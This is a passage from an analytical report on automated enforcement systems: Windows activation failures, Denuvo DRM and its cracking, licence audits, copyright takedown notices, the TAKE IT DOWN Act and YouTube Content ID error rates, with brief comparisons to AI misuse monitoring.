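Microsoft did not hide WGA in this way, and it had considered what would happen if its servers failed. But on 24 August 2007 the servers began rejecting genuine copies of Windows XP and Vista. The fault lasted from about 3:30 pm Pacific time until about 11:15 the next morning and affected fewer than 12,000 systems, according to Microsoft's *Windows Genuine Advantage (WGA)* (2007). Microsoft learned of it from posts on its forum and calls to customer support.

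Microsoft's *So what happened?* attributes the failure to human error. Staff accidentally sent unfinished code to the live servers before those servers had received a related upgrade to product key encryption. The servers then rejected valid requests. Engineers reversed the change and fixed activation within thirty minutes. They assumed that this had also fixed validation, the later check that a copy is still genuine, but they had no monitoring to show that it hadn't.

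Microsoft had designed the system to treat every copy as genuine if the servers were unreachable. This didn't help, because the servers were running normally but returning wrong answers. The company therefore insisted that the event was not an outage. In *Windows Genuine Advantage Outage*, an independent analyst's report, Cherry (2007) criticised Microsoft for refusing to use the word and saw some "operational naivete" in the failure. Microsoft's distinction made no difference to customers, but it was technically sound and matters when designing a remote check, because a fallback for unreachable servers doesn't protect against wrong answers from working ones.

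Vista users' computers still worked, but without the visual effects and a feature that speeded up the machine. The built-in security program still found threats but removed only the severe ones. The screen displayed a message that the copy of Windows was not genuine. Computerworld's *Vista, XP owners considered pirates after WGA meltdown* reports that some customers posted an email, apparently from Microsoft's support staff, telling them to try again the following Tuesday. The servers were working again by Saturday, but customers had to repeat the check and restart their computers. In a comment under Microsoft's explanation, one customer, a software consultant in Germany, described having accused a son and a daughter's friend of stealing the licence key.

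Twelve thousand is a tiny share of the world's Windows computers, partly because most of them didn't need to check in that night. More frequent checks catch pirates sooner, but they also expose many more machines to the maker's mistakes. If every machine checked in once a fortnight, at evenly spread times, a twenty-hour fault would reach about 6% of them. If every machine checked in daily, the same fault would reach about 83%.

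In December 2007 Microsoft announced softer penalties. The next major update to Vista would show persistent warnings on unlicensed computers instead of disabling most of their functions.

### Denuvo and the value of twelve weeks

The best evidence on whether these checks make money comes from Denuvo, a system for PC games, as the Sony BMG and Windows cases provide little. Denuvo is made by an Austrian company of the same name, owned by the security firm Irdeto. It combines a licence check with code that makes the game hard to alter. A player's computer contacts Denuvo's server and receives a token tied to that machine. Until recently, the player needed a new token only after significant changes to the computer, according to Tech4Gamers' *2K Adds Mandatory 14-Day Checks To PC Games Following Denuvo Cracks*.

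Hackers usually broke Denuvo eventually, but the time they needed ranged from days to many months depending on the game. William Volckmann, a research associate at the University of North Carolina, used these differences to estimate what the protection was worth. The sample was 86 Denuvo games released between September 2014 and the end of 2022 on Steam, the largest online shop for PC games. Publishers rarely disclose weekly sales, so Volckmann estimated them from new reviews and player counts, according to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*.

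The method works only if the timing of the cracks was close to random. If hackers had gone for the best-selling games first, comparing cracked with uncracked games would have been misleading. Volckmann found that neither price nor ratings explained which games were cracked sooner, according to heise online's *Games*. This makes near-random timing more plausible, but the games may still have differed in other ways.

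WN Hub's *Study* (2024) reports that a game cracked in its first week earned about 20% less in total than it would have with its protection intact. The loss fell to about 5% for a crack after six weeks and nearly zero after twelve. Volckmann concluded that publishers have little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, and could remove it then at minimal cost and perhaps win over some players who dislike it.

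This is good evidence that a temporary barrier can pay for itself. A contract stolen from the games studio Crytek reportedly put Denuvo's fee at up to €140,000 for the first year. If a game would otherwise be cracked in its first week, avoiding a 20% loss covers that fee once the game earns more than €700,000. But every game in the sample had Denuvo, so the study could not measure how many people refuse to buy a game because of it. It also did not count the problems that failed checks cause players. In November 2021, buyers of several games could not start them for some hours, reportedly because Denuvo had let a domain name lapse.

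Zhang found the opposite for music downloads, but those albums were also on sale as unprotected CDs, while a new PC game with Denuvo may have no unlocked version. A game also earns much of its money in the first weeks, so even a short delay in cracking it protects a large share of that money. Many publishers seem to have understood this before anyone published an estimate. *Denuvo sues voices38 over 26 alleged game cracks* (McNally, 2026) notes that Denuvo charges by subscription and that publishers often quietly remove it after a few months.

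### How Denuvo stands in 2026

In 2026 publishers could no longer count on the delay. PCGamesN's *Denuvo dealt major blow* reports that by the spring, hackers said they had a way round Denuvo in every game that used it except those for virtual-reality headsets. Players could run some new games without paying on the day of release, but they first had to switch off some of Windows' security features, a deterrent for anyone who did not trust software from a pirate site.

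An anonymous hacker, voices38, removed that deterrent for a growing number of games by taking out the protection. Notebookcheck's *Mortal Kombat is 1 of 6 Denuvo games cracked in 24 hours* reports that voices38 and another hacker released cracks for six games in about 24 hours on 5 and 6 September. None of the six was new, so their publishers probably lost little. But voices38 had also cracked Capcom's *Pragmata* in around a month and a new *LEGO Batman* game almost as soon as it went on sale. Volckmann's data, which end in 2022, still show what twelve weeks of protection are worth, but Denuvo can no longer reliably protect a game for that long.

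Irdeto promised updated versions in March and said they would not slow games down. In April the publisher 2K reportedly added a stricter check to three games, including *NBA 2K26* and *Marvel's Midnight Suns*. The games' tokens now expire after two weeks, and a game will not start until the player goes online for a new one. Tom's Hardware's *Denuvo has been bypassed in all single player games it previously protected* explains that the general bypass cannot imitate an answer from Denuvo's server, though a full crack could remove the check. The check is certain to affect paying customers who play offline. VGC's *As hackers say they’ve cracked Denuvo DRM* points out that someone who takes a portable console on a trip after two weeks without playing may be unable to start the game.

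In September Denuvo sued the game cracker voices38 in California over 26 games. Denuvo doesn't own the copyright in any of them, so it relied on section 1201, which lets anyone harmed by a bypass sue. Van der Sar believes this is the company's first American lawsuit against a cracker (*Denuvo Sues Game Cracker 'voices38' for Bypassing its Anti-Tamper DRM*). Even if Denuvo never identifies the defendant, a judgment could make it easier to get accounts and download links removed.

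Denuvo has so far learned little about who voices38 is. The court allowed it to demand records from the chat service Discord, the forum site Reddit and Valve, which runs Steam. Discord had no name, email address or internet address for the account, and Reddit objected and handed over nothing. Valve supplied records of seven accounts with seven different email addresses and logins or payments from several countries. Van der Sar reports in *Denuvo Fails to Unmask Game Cracker 'voices38', Eyes Private Tracker and Crypto* that Denuvo asked for 90 more days in late November and that voices38 was still releasing cracks. The film studios had more success against RealNetworks, a licensed company with an office and money to lose.

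### Audits as a source of income

Businesses are in a weaker position than voices38 because they have known names and addresses, and most have signed a contract that lets the supplier inspect how they use its software. In a licence audit, the supplier asks a customer to count its installations and users, often with tools the supplier provides. The supplier then compares this count with what the customer bought and bills for any shortfall. The two sides negotiate and frequently settle on a larger purchase.

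Whether a customer has too few licences often depends on how the licence terms are interpreted. In 2015 the food company Mars sued Oracle, which sells database software, over an audit. Mars complained that Oracle wanted fees for machines that could have run Oracle's software but did not, and said it had already handed over 233,089 pages of documents. The companies ended the case within months, before the court decided who was right. In 2017 the English High Court ruled that the drinks company Diageo needed licences for people who used SAP's business software only through other programs. SAP had claimed about £54.5 million.

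In a lawsuit filed in 2018, Oracle shareholders alleged, partly on the word of former employees, that sales staff threatened customers with large audit bills and then offered to reduce them if the customers subscribed to Oracle's cloud services. They said this made demand for those services look stronger than it was. Oracle denied wrongdoing and settled for $17.5 million in 2022, so no court decided whether the allegation was true.

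Many audits still rely on documents and one-off measurements. Licence telemetry also lets vendors find suspects continuously, including companies that never bought a licence and so never agreed to an audit. Siemens, which sells design software to engineers, has sued groups of unnamed users in Texas after their unlicensed copies reported back to it, and asked the court to make internet providers identify them. A record of an employer's network, the number of machines and the hours of use is both evidence and a sales lead. Nobody outside the industry has a good figure for the income this produces, and the published estimates come mostly from companies that sell tracking tools.

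These records can also be misleading. An unlicensed copy on a company's network may belong to a visitor or to an employee who installed it without permission. The supplier risks little by sending a demand on weak evidence, because the company that receives it has to search its own records to answer.

### Why it needed so little new law

The film studios had to persuade the makers of DVD players to cooperate and then persuade Congress to pass a law. A software company can start collecting licence data without doing either, because it writes the program and runs the server. It can also change the terms later through an update. 2K, for example, added a fortnightly online check to *NBA 2K25* after people had bought the game without one. Techdirt's *With Denuvo Completely Defeated, 2K Turns To Annoying Online Check In Requirement* (2026) calls this anti-consumer and relays claims that neither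 the shop page nor the licence terms properly disclosed the check. Customers who refuse such updates may also have to give up security fixes and online play.

Existing law still helped. Companies rely on contracts and copyright to collect payment from businesses, and on section 1201 to pursue people who break the checks. The laws that restrained Sony BMG were also old, mainly general rules against unfair and deceptive business practices. They worked slowly, as the FTC's order became final nineteen months after the recall, and the order bound only Sony BMG.

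Software that reports on its users is attractive to the company that sells it even when it catches few pirates, because the data are useful. Sony BMG wanted to know what its customers listened to, and a supplier of business software wants to know which customers might owe it money. In both cases, the company that pays for the checks gains from them directly. A chip maker has much less to gain from chips that signal their location, because these mainly serve a government's export controls.

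Customers bear most of the harm from errors. Microsoft's customers had to repair the effects of its mistake themselves, and the consultant in Germany lost two hours on the phone and online. Sony BMG had to pay, but not much. California's penalties came to about 67 cents for each of the roughly 930,000 discs that people in the state had bought. A company in this position has little reason to look for errors beyond those that embarrass it.

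Competition restrains companies to some extent. Players can wait until a publisher drops Denuvo or buy from a shop that sells games without DRM. Sony BMG abandoned its protected discs before any FTC order. A business that keeps its accounts in one supplier's database can't switch as easily, and suppliers know this when they audit it.

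## Automated takedown notices, from file sharing to AI-made intimate images

Software makers can find unlicensed copies because their programs report to the makers' servers. Record labels and film studios have no such link to a song or film on someone else's website, so they must find the copy themselves and persuade the site's operator to remove it. Since 1998, American law has encouraged websites to cooperate by shielding them from damages if they promptly remove what copyright owners complain about. Large copyright owners later automated their complaints. In 2025, Congress adopted a similar procedure for sexual images posted without the consent of the person shown, including images made with AI.

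### The bargain in section 512

Section 512 of the copyright statute sets the rules for notice and takedown. Congress passed it in the same Act as the ban on breaking digital locks. Copyright owners had wanted internet companies to be liable for their users' posts, as a publisher is for a book. The companies replied that nobody could vet millions of posts in advance. Under the compromise, a company that hosts users' files owes no damages for infringement by those users if it does not know about the infringement, earns nothing directly from infringement it could control, and acts quickly once it learns of a problem. Search engines get similar protection, as do access providers, which only connect people to the internet and do not have to respond to takedown notices.

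Section 512, in the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights*, lists what a notice must contain. The sender must sign it, identify the work and the copy, give contact details and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorised. The sender must also declare, under penalty of perjury, that they are acting for the copyright owner, but need not swear that the material infringes. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* notes that a host never has to comply. If it ignores a notice, it may have to defend itself in court without section 512's protection from liability.

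After removing material, the host must tell the user, who can send a counter-notice saying the removal was a mistake. The user has to say this under penalty of perjury, give a name, address and telephone number, and agree that a federal court can hear the case. The host restores the material 10 to 14 business days later unless the complainant sues.

Few people use this remedy. Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016), in *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, surveyed and interviewed nearly three dozen online companies and notice senders, and only one reported receiving more than a handful of counter-notices a year. Users know little about copyright, the notices frighten them, and many do not want to give a stranger their address. (YouTube has a separate dispute process for Content ID matches.)

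To keep the shield, a company must also have a policy of closing the accounts of "repeat infringers" in "appropriate circumstances", but the statute defines neither phrase. Most companies count strikes, and one that Urban and colleagues interviewed suspended anyone who received a second notice. A notice is only an accusation, so people can lose their accounts without anyone proving that they infringed copyright.

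The penalty for false notices is weak. A sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing must pay the damages this causes, including legal fees. In 2007 Stephanie Lenz posted a 29-second video of a toddler dancing to a Prince song, and Universal had YouTube remove it. YouTube restored the video about six weeks later, and Lenz sued. The Ninth Circuit appeals court ruled that copyright owners must consider fair use before they send a notice, but that an honest belief that the use is not fair is enough, even if it is unreasonable. An early version of the opinion suggested that software could do part of this review. The court deleted that passage in 2016, which left automated senders without guidance. The parties settled in 2018.

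Loren (2011) noted that few people had brought claims over false takedown notices. One reason is that they were likely to win little. A copyright owner can win up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringes, without proving any loss. The victim of a false notice can recover only proven losses, which are close to nothing for a home video.

### Why a host removes when in doubt

Suppose, using invented figures, that a host is 95% sure an upload is lawful. Removing a lawful upload costs the host $2 in advertising and goodwill. If the upload infringes and the host leaves it up, there is a 1% chance that the owner will sue and win $30,000, so the host loses $300 on average.

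| | Upload is lawful (95%) | Upload infringes (5%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove it | $2 | $0 | $1.90 |
| Leave it up | $0 | $300 | $15 |

Leaving the upload alone costs the host about eight times as much as removing it, even though the notice is probably wrong. The host would have to be more than 99.3% sure that the notice was wrong before refusing became the less expensive choice. It could ask a lawyer, but that would cost more than $15. The user can't do much to change this calculation, because the law protects hosts that remove material in good faith and follow the counter-notice procedure, and many hosts limit their liability further in their terms of service.

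One company told Urban and colleagues that every decision to reject a notice meant "betting the company". Some hosts still reviewed doubtful notices carefully, partly because users might leave and partly because their staff cared about free expression. Lawsuits over failing to warn the police could make AI companies similarly cautious, leading them to report too many users.

### An infringement notice for a printer

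File sharing posed a different problem for copyright owners because there was often no host to complain to. In BitTorrent, a popular file-sharing system, users download pieces of a file directly from one another. A server called a tracker gives each newcomer the internet addresses of people sharing the file. Firms working for copyright owners collected these addresses and sent notices to the internet providers that had assigned them.

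*Challenges and Directions for Monitoring P2P File Sharing Networks* (Piatek, Kohno and Krishnamurthy, 2008) describes how computer scientists at the University of Washington discovered by accident that some firms sent copyright infringement notices on very little evidence. In August 2007 the researchers were measuring BitTorrent traffic with software that asked trackers for lists covering more than 55,000 groups of file sharers but never uploaded or downloaded any of the files. The university still received 206 infringement notices, all of them false. The researchers repeated the exercise in May 2008, this time hoping for complaints, and got another 281 false notices.

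Eighteen of the notices in the second experiment concerned devices that had never joined the network. The researchers had got some trackers to list the devices' addresses. Three printers received nine notices in total, a desktop computer received five, and a wireless access point received four.

The firms used indirect detection, which treats an address on a tracker's list as proof of sharing. Direct detection means connecting to the address, downloading part of the file and checking it. The researchers estimated that verifying a month of their own observations this way would have taken 25 terabytes of traffic instead of 2.5. Direct detection would also have made the firms easier to spot and block. It is reasonable to use a signal that takes little effort to collect when deciding what to check, as with Anthropic's first-stage classifier, but the enforcement firms sent accusations without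 checking further.

Indirect detection can produce a false accusation by accident. If someone shares a film from a laptop in a café and then leaves, the café's network may give the same address to the next customer while that address is still on the tracker's list. Direct detection would avoid this mistake, but it identifies only a connection and does not show whether the subscriber or a guest was using it.

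The experiment showed that false notices were easy to trigger and that more than one firm sent them. It did not measure how common they were among ordinary users, most of whom appear on a tracker's list because they are sharing the file. Outsiders had few other ways to check. Chothia et al. observed in 2012 that the enforcement firms had never made their methods public and seemed keen to keep courts from examining their evidence.

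The process also sped up between the two experiments. The median delay between a sighting and its notice fell from 49 hours to 21, and more notices arrived in a machine-readable format. Staff at the university had been checking notices by hand and catching some errors before the notices reached users, which becomes harder as the volume grows.

### What a hundred million requests contained

By 2013, copyright owners were sending too many takedown requests for anyone to check each one by hand. Urban and colleagues obtained six months of requests, more than 108 million in total, from Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices. Of these, 99.8% asked Google to remove links from its web search results. The researchers and a team of law students examined a random sample of 1,826 requests, all of which appeared to come from automated systems.

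In the sample, 4.2% of requests targeted material that clearly did not match the work they named. One request on behalf of the singer Usher targeted the film *The House of Usher*, and another named the television series *Girls* but targeted *New Girl*. Across the whole archive, 4.2% would be about 4.5 million requests, though the margin of error gives a range of 2 million to 7 million.

The study also found that 28.4% of requests raised questions about their validity. About 15% of the sample may not have met the statute's requirements, usually because the requests did not clearly identify the material or the work. About 7% targeted possible fair uses, such as remixes, and about 2% concerned something other than copyright, such as a trademark. TorrentFreak's *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”* includes the 4.2% in the 28.4%, but the study is unclear about this.

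The 4.2% figure is the better estimate of outright error, because a questionable request is one that a person should look at, and many would turn out to be justified. But the reviewers gave senders the benefit of the doubt. In about a quarter of cases the material was no longer online, and they assumed the request was valid unless something else looked wrong.

Some of the errors were easy to avoid. One enforcement agent sent more than 57,000 requests about links to file-sharing sites that had already shut down. Most large senders had long since stopped targeting these sites, so the technology was not to blame. A mistaken request costs the sender almost nothing, so nobody has much reason to pay for better checks.

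*Google Funded Study Concludes Google Needs More Legal Protection*, a post from Nova Southeastern University, objects that Google helped pay for Urban and colleagues' study and that the sample consists mainly of notices to Google. Urban and colleagues disclosed the funding and said that Google had no say in the methods or results. The objection about the sample is sound, and they made it themselves. Their percentages describe large companies' requests to one search engine in 2013 and may not apply to small hosts or to the present. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2021) adds that many studies of wrongful removal come from academics or advocates who favour free expression, and that little comparable research covers hosts that fail to remove what they should.

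An error rate of 4.2% may even seem low for software that cannot understand what it finds. More than two-thirds of the requests concerned torrent sites or search engines for shared files, where infringement is so common that even a crude detector will usually be right. A detector of the same quality would have far lower precision if an AI company used it to screen ordinary conversations for weapons plans, because few of them contain any.

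Takedown requests sent by people were no more reliable than those sent by software. In a separate sample of 1,732 requests to Google's image search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% were questionable. One person sent more than half of the 1,732 requests, all about matters that copyright does not cover. Without that person's requests, 37% were still questionable.

Most of the online companies in the study received few notices and still reviewed them by hand. The procedure worked reasonably well for them, and copyright owners relied on it because it was much cheaper than suing. But the owners complained, with reason, that it did little against foreign pirate sites, which ignored notices or sent bogus counter-notices because they knew nobody would sue them in Ukraine.

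### False notices on purpose

Anyone who wants to hide something can claim to own the copyright in it. In 2003 Diebold, which made voting machines, sent takedown notices to internet providers after students posted leaked company emails about flaws in its products. A court found the next year that Diebold had knowingly misrepresented its rights, and the company paid $125,000. This is one of the few clear victories under the rule against false notices, and the people Diebold targeted had lawyers willing to fight.

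Some senders use notices against competitors. An earlier study by Urban and Laura Quilter looked at notices that Google received between 2002 and 2005 and found that more than half of the demands to remove search links came from businesses targeting apparent rivals. In 2023 Google sued two people it accused of using dozens of accounts to file false notices against more than 117,000 web addresses, many of them belonging to competing online shops.

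A takedown notice can do harm even if the material is later restored. In October 2008, a few weeks before the American presidential election, YouTube removed several of John McCain's campaign videos after broadcasters complained about news clips in them. The counter-notice procedure would have kept the videos offline for at least ten business days. A counter-notice must also contain the address of the person who files it, which can put people in danger. One company told Urban and colleagues about allegedly abusive ex-husbands who had filed complaints against their ex-wives' pictures to obtain the women's addresses.

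### Cox and the accused subscriber

Notices sent to internet access providers could lead to an accused customer losing their connection, a much greater loss than a video. The law did not require providers to act on individual notices, but copyright owners argued that the notices identified repeat infringers whom providers had to disconnect. Sony and other music companies sent Cox, a large American provider, more than 163,000 notices, according to TAG Alliances' *Muddied Harbors* (2026). During the two years at issue, Cox cut off 32 customers for infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills.

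In 2019 a jury ordered Cox to pay $1 billion for infringement of about 10,000 works, or nearly $100,000 per work. A customer paying $80 a month would need more than a century to pay Cox the amount awarded for one work. The verdict gave providers good reason to disconnect accused households, including some whose address had merely appeared on a list.

On 25 March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for Cox. Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026) explains that knowing about customers' infringement is no longer enough to make an access provider liable. The provider must have intended people to use its service to infringe, which requires that it encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it. Justice Sotomayor agreed with the result, but AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026) notes that she wanted to keep the broader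 test, under which a company can be liable for materially contributing to infringement.

The ruling should make access providers much less willing to disconnect people. The repeat-infringer rule is still in the statute, but only as a condition for protection from liability, which a company hardly needs if it is unlikely to be liable. Providers also still lose the monthly fee when they disconnect a customer. Some legal risk remains, because a company can also be liable if it profits from infringement that it could control. Haug Partners' *Internet Service Providers Need Not Face the Music for Consumer Piracy* reports that an appeals court had already rejected that claim against Cox and that the Supreme Court declined to review it.

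This helps households that receive false notices but hurts copyright owners, who must now pursue file sharers one at a time. Hosts may also become more willing to leave disputed uploads online. In the example above, that becomes cheaper than removing the upload if the chance of a successful lawsuit falls below about one in 800. But hosts keep the disputed files on their own servers and can face other kinds of claim, so most will probably keep removing what owners complain about.

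### A 48-hour rule for intimate images

Section 512 is of little use to someone whose former partner posts a nude photograph of them. The copyright usually belongs to the person who took the picture, so a victim can demand the removal of a selfie but probably not of a picture the partner took. If a stranger used AI to make the image, the victim took no picture and has no obvious copyright claim.

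The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, subject to several conditions and exceptions. The ban covers both real images and AI-made images that a reasonable person could not tell from real ones. The maximum sentence is two years in prison if the victim is an adult and three if the victim is a child. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) notes that the criminal ban took effect immediately, while platforms had a year to set up a removal process.

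That process applies to public websites and apps that mainly carry users' content. It places no duty on the company whose AI model made the image. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states a good-faith belief that it is nonconsensual. The platform must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The Act's safeguards are much thinner than those in section 512:

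| | Section 512 | TAKE IT DOWN Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may complain | The copyright owner or an agent | The person shown or a representative |
| Sworn statement | The sender is acting for the owner | None |
| Deadline | "Expeditiously" | 48 hours |
| Notice to the person who posted | Yes, for hosted material | Not required |
| Counter-notice | Yes, with restoration after 10 to 14 business days unless the complainant sues | None |
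| Penalty for a false request | Damages for knowing misrepresentation | None in the Act |
| Shield for mistaken removal | Yes, if the host follows the counter-notice procedure | Yes, if the platform acts in good faith on apparent facts |
| Cost of ignoring a valid request | Loss of the shield and a possible lawsuit | Enforcement by the FTC |
| Repeat offenders | The company must have a policy for closing accounts | No rule |

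A platform therefore has even more reason to remove an image than a host has to remove a song. It risks a civil penalty of more than $53,000 per violation if it wrongly refuses a request, and very little if it wrongly grants one. A platform can choose to hear appeals, but the Act does not require it to.

The case for removing intimate images quickly is strong. In 2023 a classmate in Texas used AI to make nude images of Elliston Berry, who was 14, and they stayed on Snapchat for months, until a senator's office intervened. A pirated song costs its owner a little money each day, but an intimate image can reach a victim's school, family and employer within hours, and removing it later does not make anyone forget it. The Act lets victims request removal without a lawyer or a copyright, and groups that support survivors of sexual violence campaigned for it.

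Civil-liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, warned that people would use false requests to remove lawful material, such as journalism, satire and consensual adult content. The Act's text partly supports this concern, because the criminal ban on publishing images of adults has an exception for matters of public concern but the removal process does not. The Act also exempts email without mentioning encrypted messaging, so critics fear that some services will have to scan private messages to comply. President Trump added to these worries in March 2025 when he told Congress that he planned to use the law himself because, he said, nobody was treated worse online.

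Objections to the removal process came from victims' advocates as well as free-speech campaigners. The Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, which has fought image abuse for more than a decade, welcomed the criminal ban but opposed the removal process because it considered the process too open to misuse. It also thought the process might fail victims because platforms would not reliably provide the promised help.

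Copying section 512's counter-notice into the Act would be a mistake. A counter-notice would put the image back online after about two weeks unless the victim sued, and many victims could not afford a lawsuit or would dread the publicity. A better appeal would keep the image offline while a reviewer looked at evidence from the person who posted it, such as a performer's signed release. The platform could notify that person without revealing the victim's address. A penalty for knowingly false requests would not delay genuine ones. If most requests are genuine, it makes sense to remove images before reviewing the requests, but only if someone does review them afterward.

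The platforms' duties began on 19 May 2026 (National Law Review, 2026). The next day Newsroom America reported that the FTC had sent warning letters to a dozen websites. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) invited people to report platforms that had not acted within 48 hours. This kind of enforcement addresses images that platforms failed to remove, but the Act gives people whose lawful pictures were taken down no equivalent way to complain.

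The Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive, how many they refuse or how often they are wrong. Section 512 doesn't either. Researchers could study copyright notices mainly because Google and a few other companies chose to send theirs to Lumen. An open archive of links to intimate images would harm the people the Act is meant to protect, so a regulator or an independent auditor would have to examine a sample of requests in confidence to measure the error rate.

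## YouTube Content ID

A copyright owner can send a takedown notice only after finding a copy, and another user can post the same film an hour later. Since 2007, YouTube has offered the largest owners an alternative called Content ID. The system uses fingerprint matching to compare new videos with works that owners have supplied, and acts on matches without waiting for a complaint. It made about 2.5 billion claims in 2025. Its errors are better documented than those of most automated enforcement, because YouTube has published figures on claims since 2021 and outside researchers have tested the system with thousands of uploads.

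### From reference file to claim

A copyright owner needs YouTube's permission to use Content ID. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that 7,626 rights holders had access that year and 4,454 used it. An approved owner uploads a reference file, states which rights it holds and in which countries, and chooses in advance what YouTube should do with matching videos. YouTube has to trust the owner on much of this, because there is no complete public register of copyright ownership.

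Software then reduces the reference file to a fingerprint. For sound, it usually cuts the recording into short slices, measures which frequencies stand out in each, and stores the pattern as a series of compact codes. Background noise or a poor microphone changes some of the codes but leaves most intact. If enough codes from a new upload match those of a reference file, in the same order, the software reports a match.

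A song has one copyright in the composition and another in each recording of it. A cover version uses the composition but not the original recording, so its audio would not match the original's. Content ID therefore also compares melodies to detect covers. This can cause mistaken matches in classical music, where hundreds of performers may have recorded the same notes.

When Content ID finds a match, it automatically makes a claim and applies the action the copyright owner has chosen. According to YouTube's *Learn about copyright claims*, the owner can block the video, run advertisements on it and collect the revenue, or track how many people watch it. The choice can differ by country. However, YouTube blocks vertical videos of one to three minutes if they have any active claim, even if the owner only wanted to track them.

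An uploader who thinks a claim is wrong can dispute it, but the dispute goes to the claimant. YouTube says it doesn't mediate copyright disputes. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request the video's removal, and that the claim expires if the claimant does nothing. If the claimant upholds the claim, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days to release the claim or send a formal removal request under section 512, the law behind takedown notices.

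When YouTube receives a valid removal request, it takes the video down and puts a strike on the uploader's channel. It can close a channel that gets three strikes within 90 days. The uploader's last resort is a counter-notice, after which YouTube restores the video unless the claimant sues. In 2025, 10,698 claims reached the counter-notice stage, and fewer than 1% of them led to a lawsuit. Before that stage, the claimant decides whether its own claim was right, and the uploader risks more with each step.

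### A billion-dollar lawsuit

Google bought YouTube in late 2006 for $1.65 billion, which gave copyright owners a rich company to sue. In March 2007 Viacom, the owner of MTV and Paramount Pictures, sued for $1 billion over about 160,000 clips that it said users had posted without permission. Record labels had also threatened to sue. YouTube began introducing Content ID that October.

Viacom itself had trouble telling which clips were unauthorised. YouTube said in 2010 that Viacom's marketers had secretly uploaded clips to promote its programmes, and that Viacom had demanded the removal of some of these clips and later asked for them back. Fingerprint matching could not have separated the promotional uploads from pirated ones, because the footage was the same and only the uploader's permission differed.

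The case also put viewers' privacy at risk. In 2008 the judge ordered YouTube to give Viacom records of who had watched which videos, including login names and IP addresses. After a public outcry, the two companies agreed to disguise the viewers' identities before YouTube handed over the records.

YouTube won in the trial court in 2010. An appeals court revived the case in 2012, the trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013, and the companies settled in 2014, reportedly without any payment. No court held that YouTube needed Content ID. Section 512 expressly lets a host keep its protection from damages without monitoring its service. But YouTube wanted licences from the labels and studios, and it could not know in 2007 that it would win.

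### Why owners leave the copies online

Content ID outlasted the lawsuit because it made money. Rights holders chose to take the advertising revenue in more than 90% of claims in 2025. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that YouTube had paid them over $12 billion by the end of 2024. The total was just over $9 billion two years earlier, so YouTube was paying roughly $1.5 billion a year. With about two billion claims a year, the average claim earns the rights holder less than a dollar. A few popular videos earn far more, but for most claims neither side has much reason to spend time checking who is right.

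This arrangement also changes the host's incentives. A website that removes a lawful video after a complaint loses a little advertising revenue and goodwill. If the claimant instead takes a share of the advertising revenue, YouTube keeps the video, its audience and its own share, and the uploader bears nearly all the loss from a mistaken claim. Labels and studios also gain, because they can earn a little from an unauthorised copy of an old song and still block a leaked film.

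Facebook introduced a similar tool called Rights Manager in 2016, and TikTok also matches uploads against owners' works. Such systems are expensive to build. Google's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report* puts the company's investment in copyright tools at hundreds of millions of dollars. Smaller sites can buy matching services from specialist companies, but a filter is mostly a cost for them because they seldom have enough advertising to turn copies into income for anyone.

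AI misuse monitoring has no equivalent of the ad revenue that copyright holders can earn through Content ID. An AI company cannot share what it earns from a dangerous request with the people the request endangers, and it may lose a customer if it blocks a harmless one.

### Article 17 and the Polish challenge

In 2019 the European Union turned what YouTube did voluntarily into something close to a legal duty. Article 17 of its copyright directive covers large services that organise and promote users' uploads for profit. It treats these services as making the works available themselves, so they need a licence. A service without one is liable unless it has made its best efforts to get a licence and to keep out works that owners have identified, and has promptly removed other works after a notice and tried to stop them from coming back. Young, small companies have lighter duties.

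Millions of people signed a petition against the proposed directive because they expected it to force websites to filter uploads. The directive never mentions filters, and it rules out a general duty to monitor. It also forbids platforms to block lawful material and protects quotation, criticism, caricature, parody and pastiche by name. Users must have access to a complaints procedure in which a person reviews the decision. The directive left unclear how a platform could check millions of uploads for protected works without monitoring them, or recognise a parody with software that only finds copies.

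Poland asked the EU's highest court to strike down the copyright directive's requirement that platforms block unauthorized uploads of copyrighted works, arguing that it violated freedom of expression. In April 2022 the Court of Justice accepted Poland's arguments that the largest platforms could not comply without automatic filters and that checking uploads before publication restricts free expression. It still upheld the requirement, because the directive includes safeguards and because owners must first supply information about their works.

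The court attached the condition that a filter must adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads. A filter that cannot do this, and might therefore block lawful uploads, is incompatible with freedom of expression. The court added that a platform cannot be required to block an upload if it would have to make its own legal assessment to know that it is unlawful. This seems to limit automatic blocking to obvious cases, such as a complete copy of a new film, and to require that a plausible parody go online first. The court did not say how many mistakes are too many, and it left much of the detail to national governments.

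Under a German law from 2021, a platform must presume that a video uses someone else's work lawfully if it contains less than half of that work, mixes it with other material and uses no more than 15 seconds of film or sound. The platform must keep the video online while it considers any complaint. The 15-second limit is a poor test of whether something is a parody, but software can measure it. Users can also mark longer extracts as lawful.

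### How many claims are wrong

Content ID made 2,502,941,368 claims in 2025, 14% more than the year before, and accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. In 2024, copyright owners made 0.31% of Content ID claims by hand, and uploaders were about twice as likely to dispute these as the automatic ones. This may be because people are less accurate than the software, but they also tend to claim the difficult cases that it missed.

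Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 of the claims made in 2025, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes. About 8.7 million claims were therefore overturned, or roughly one in every 290 claims made. The total is a little higher because some uploaders who lost a dispute appealed, and 75% of appeals succeeded.

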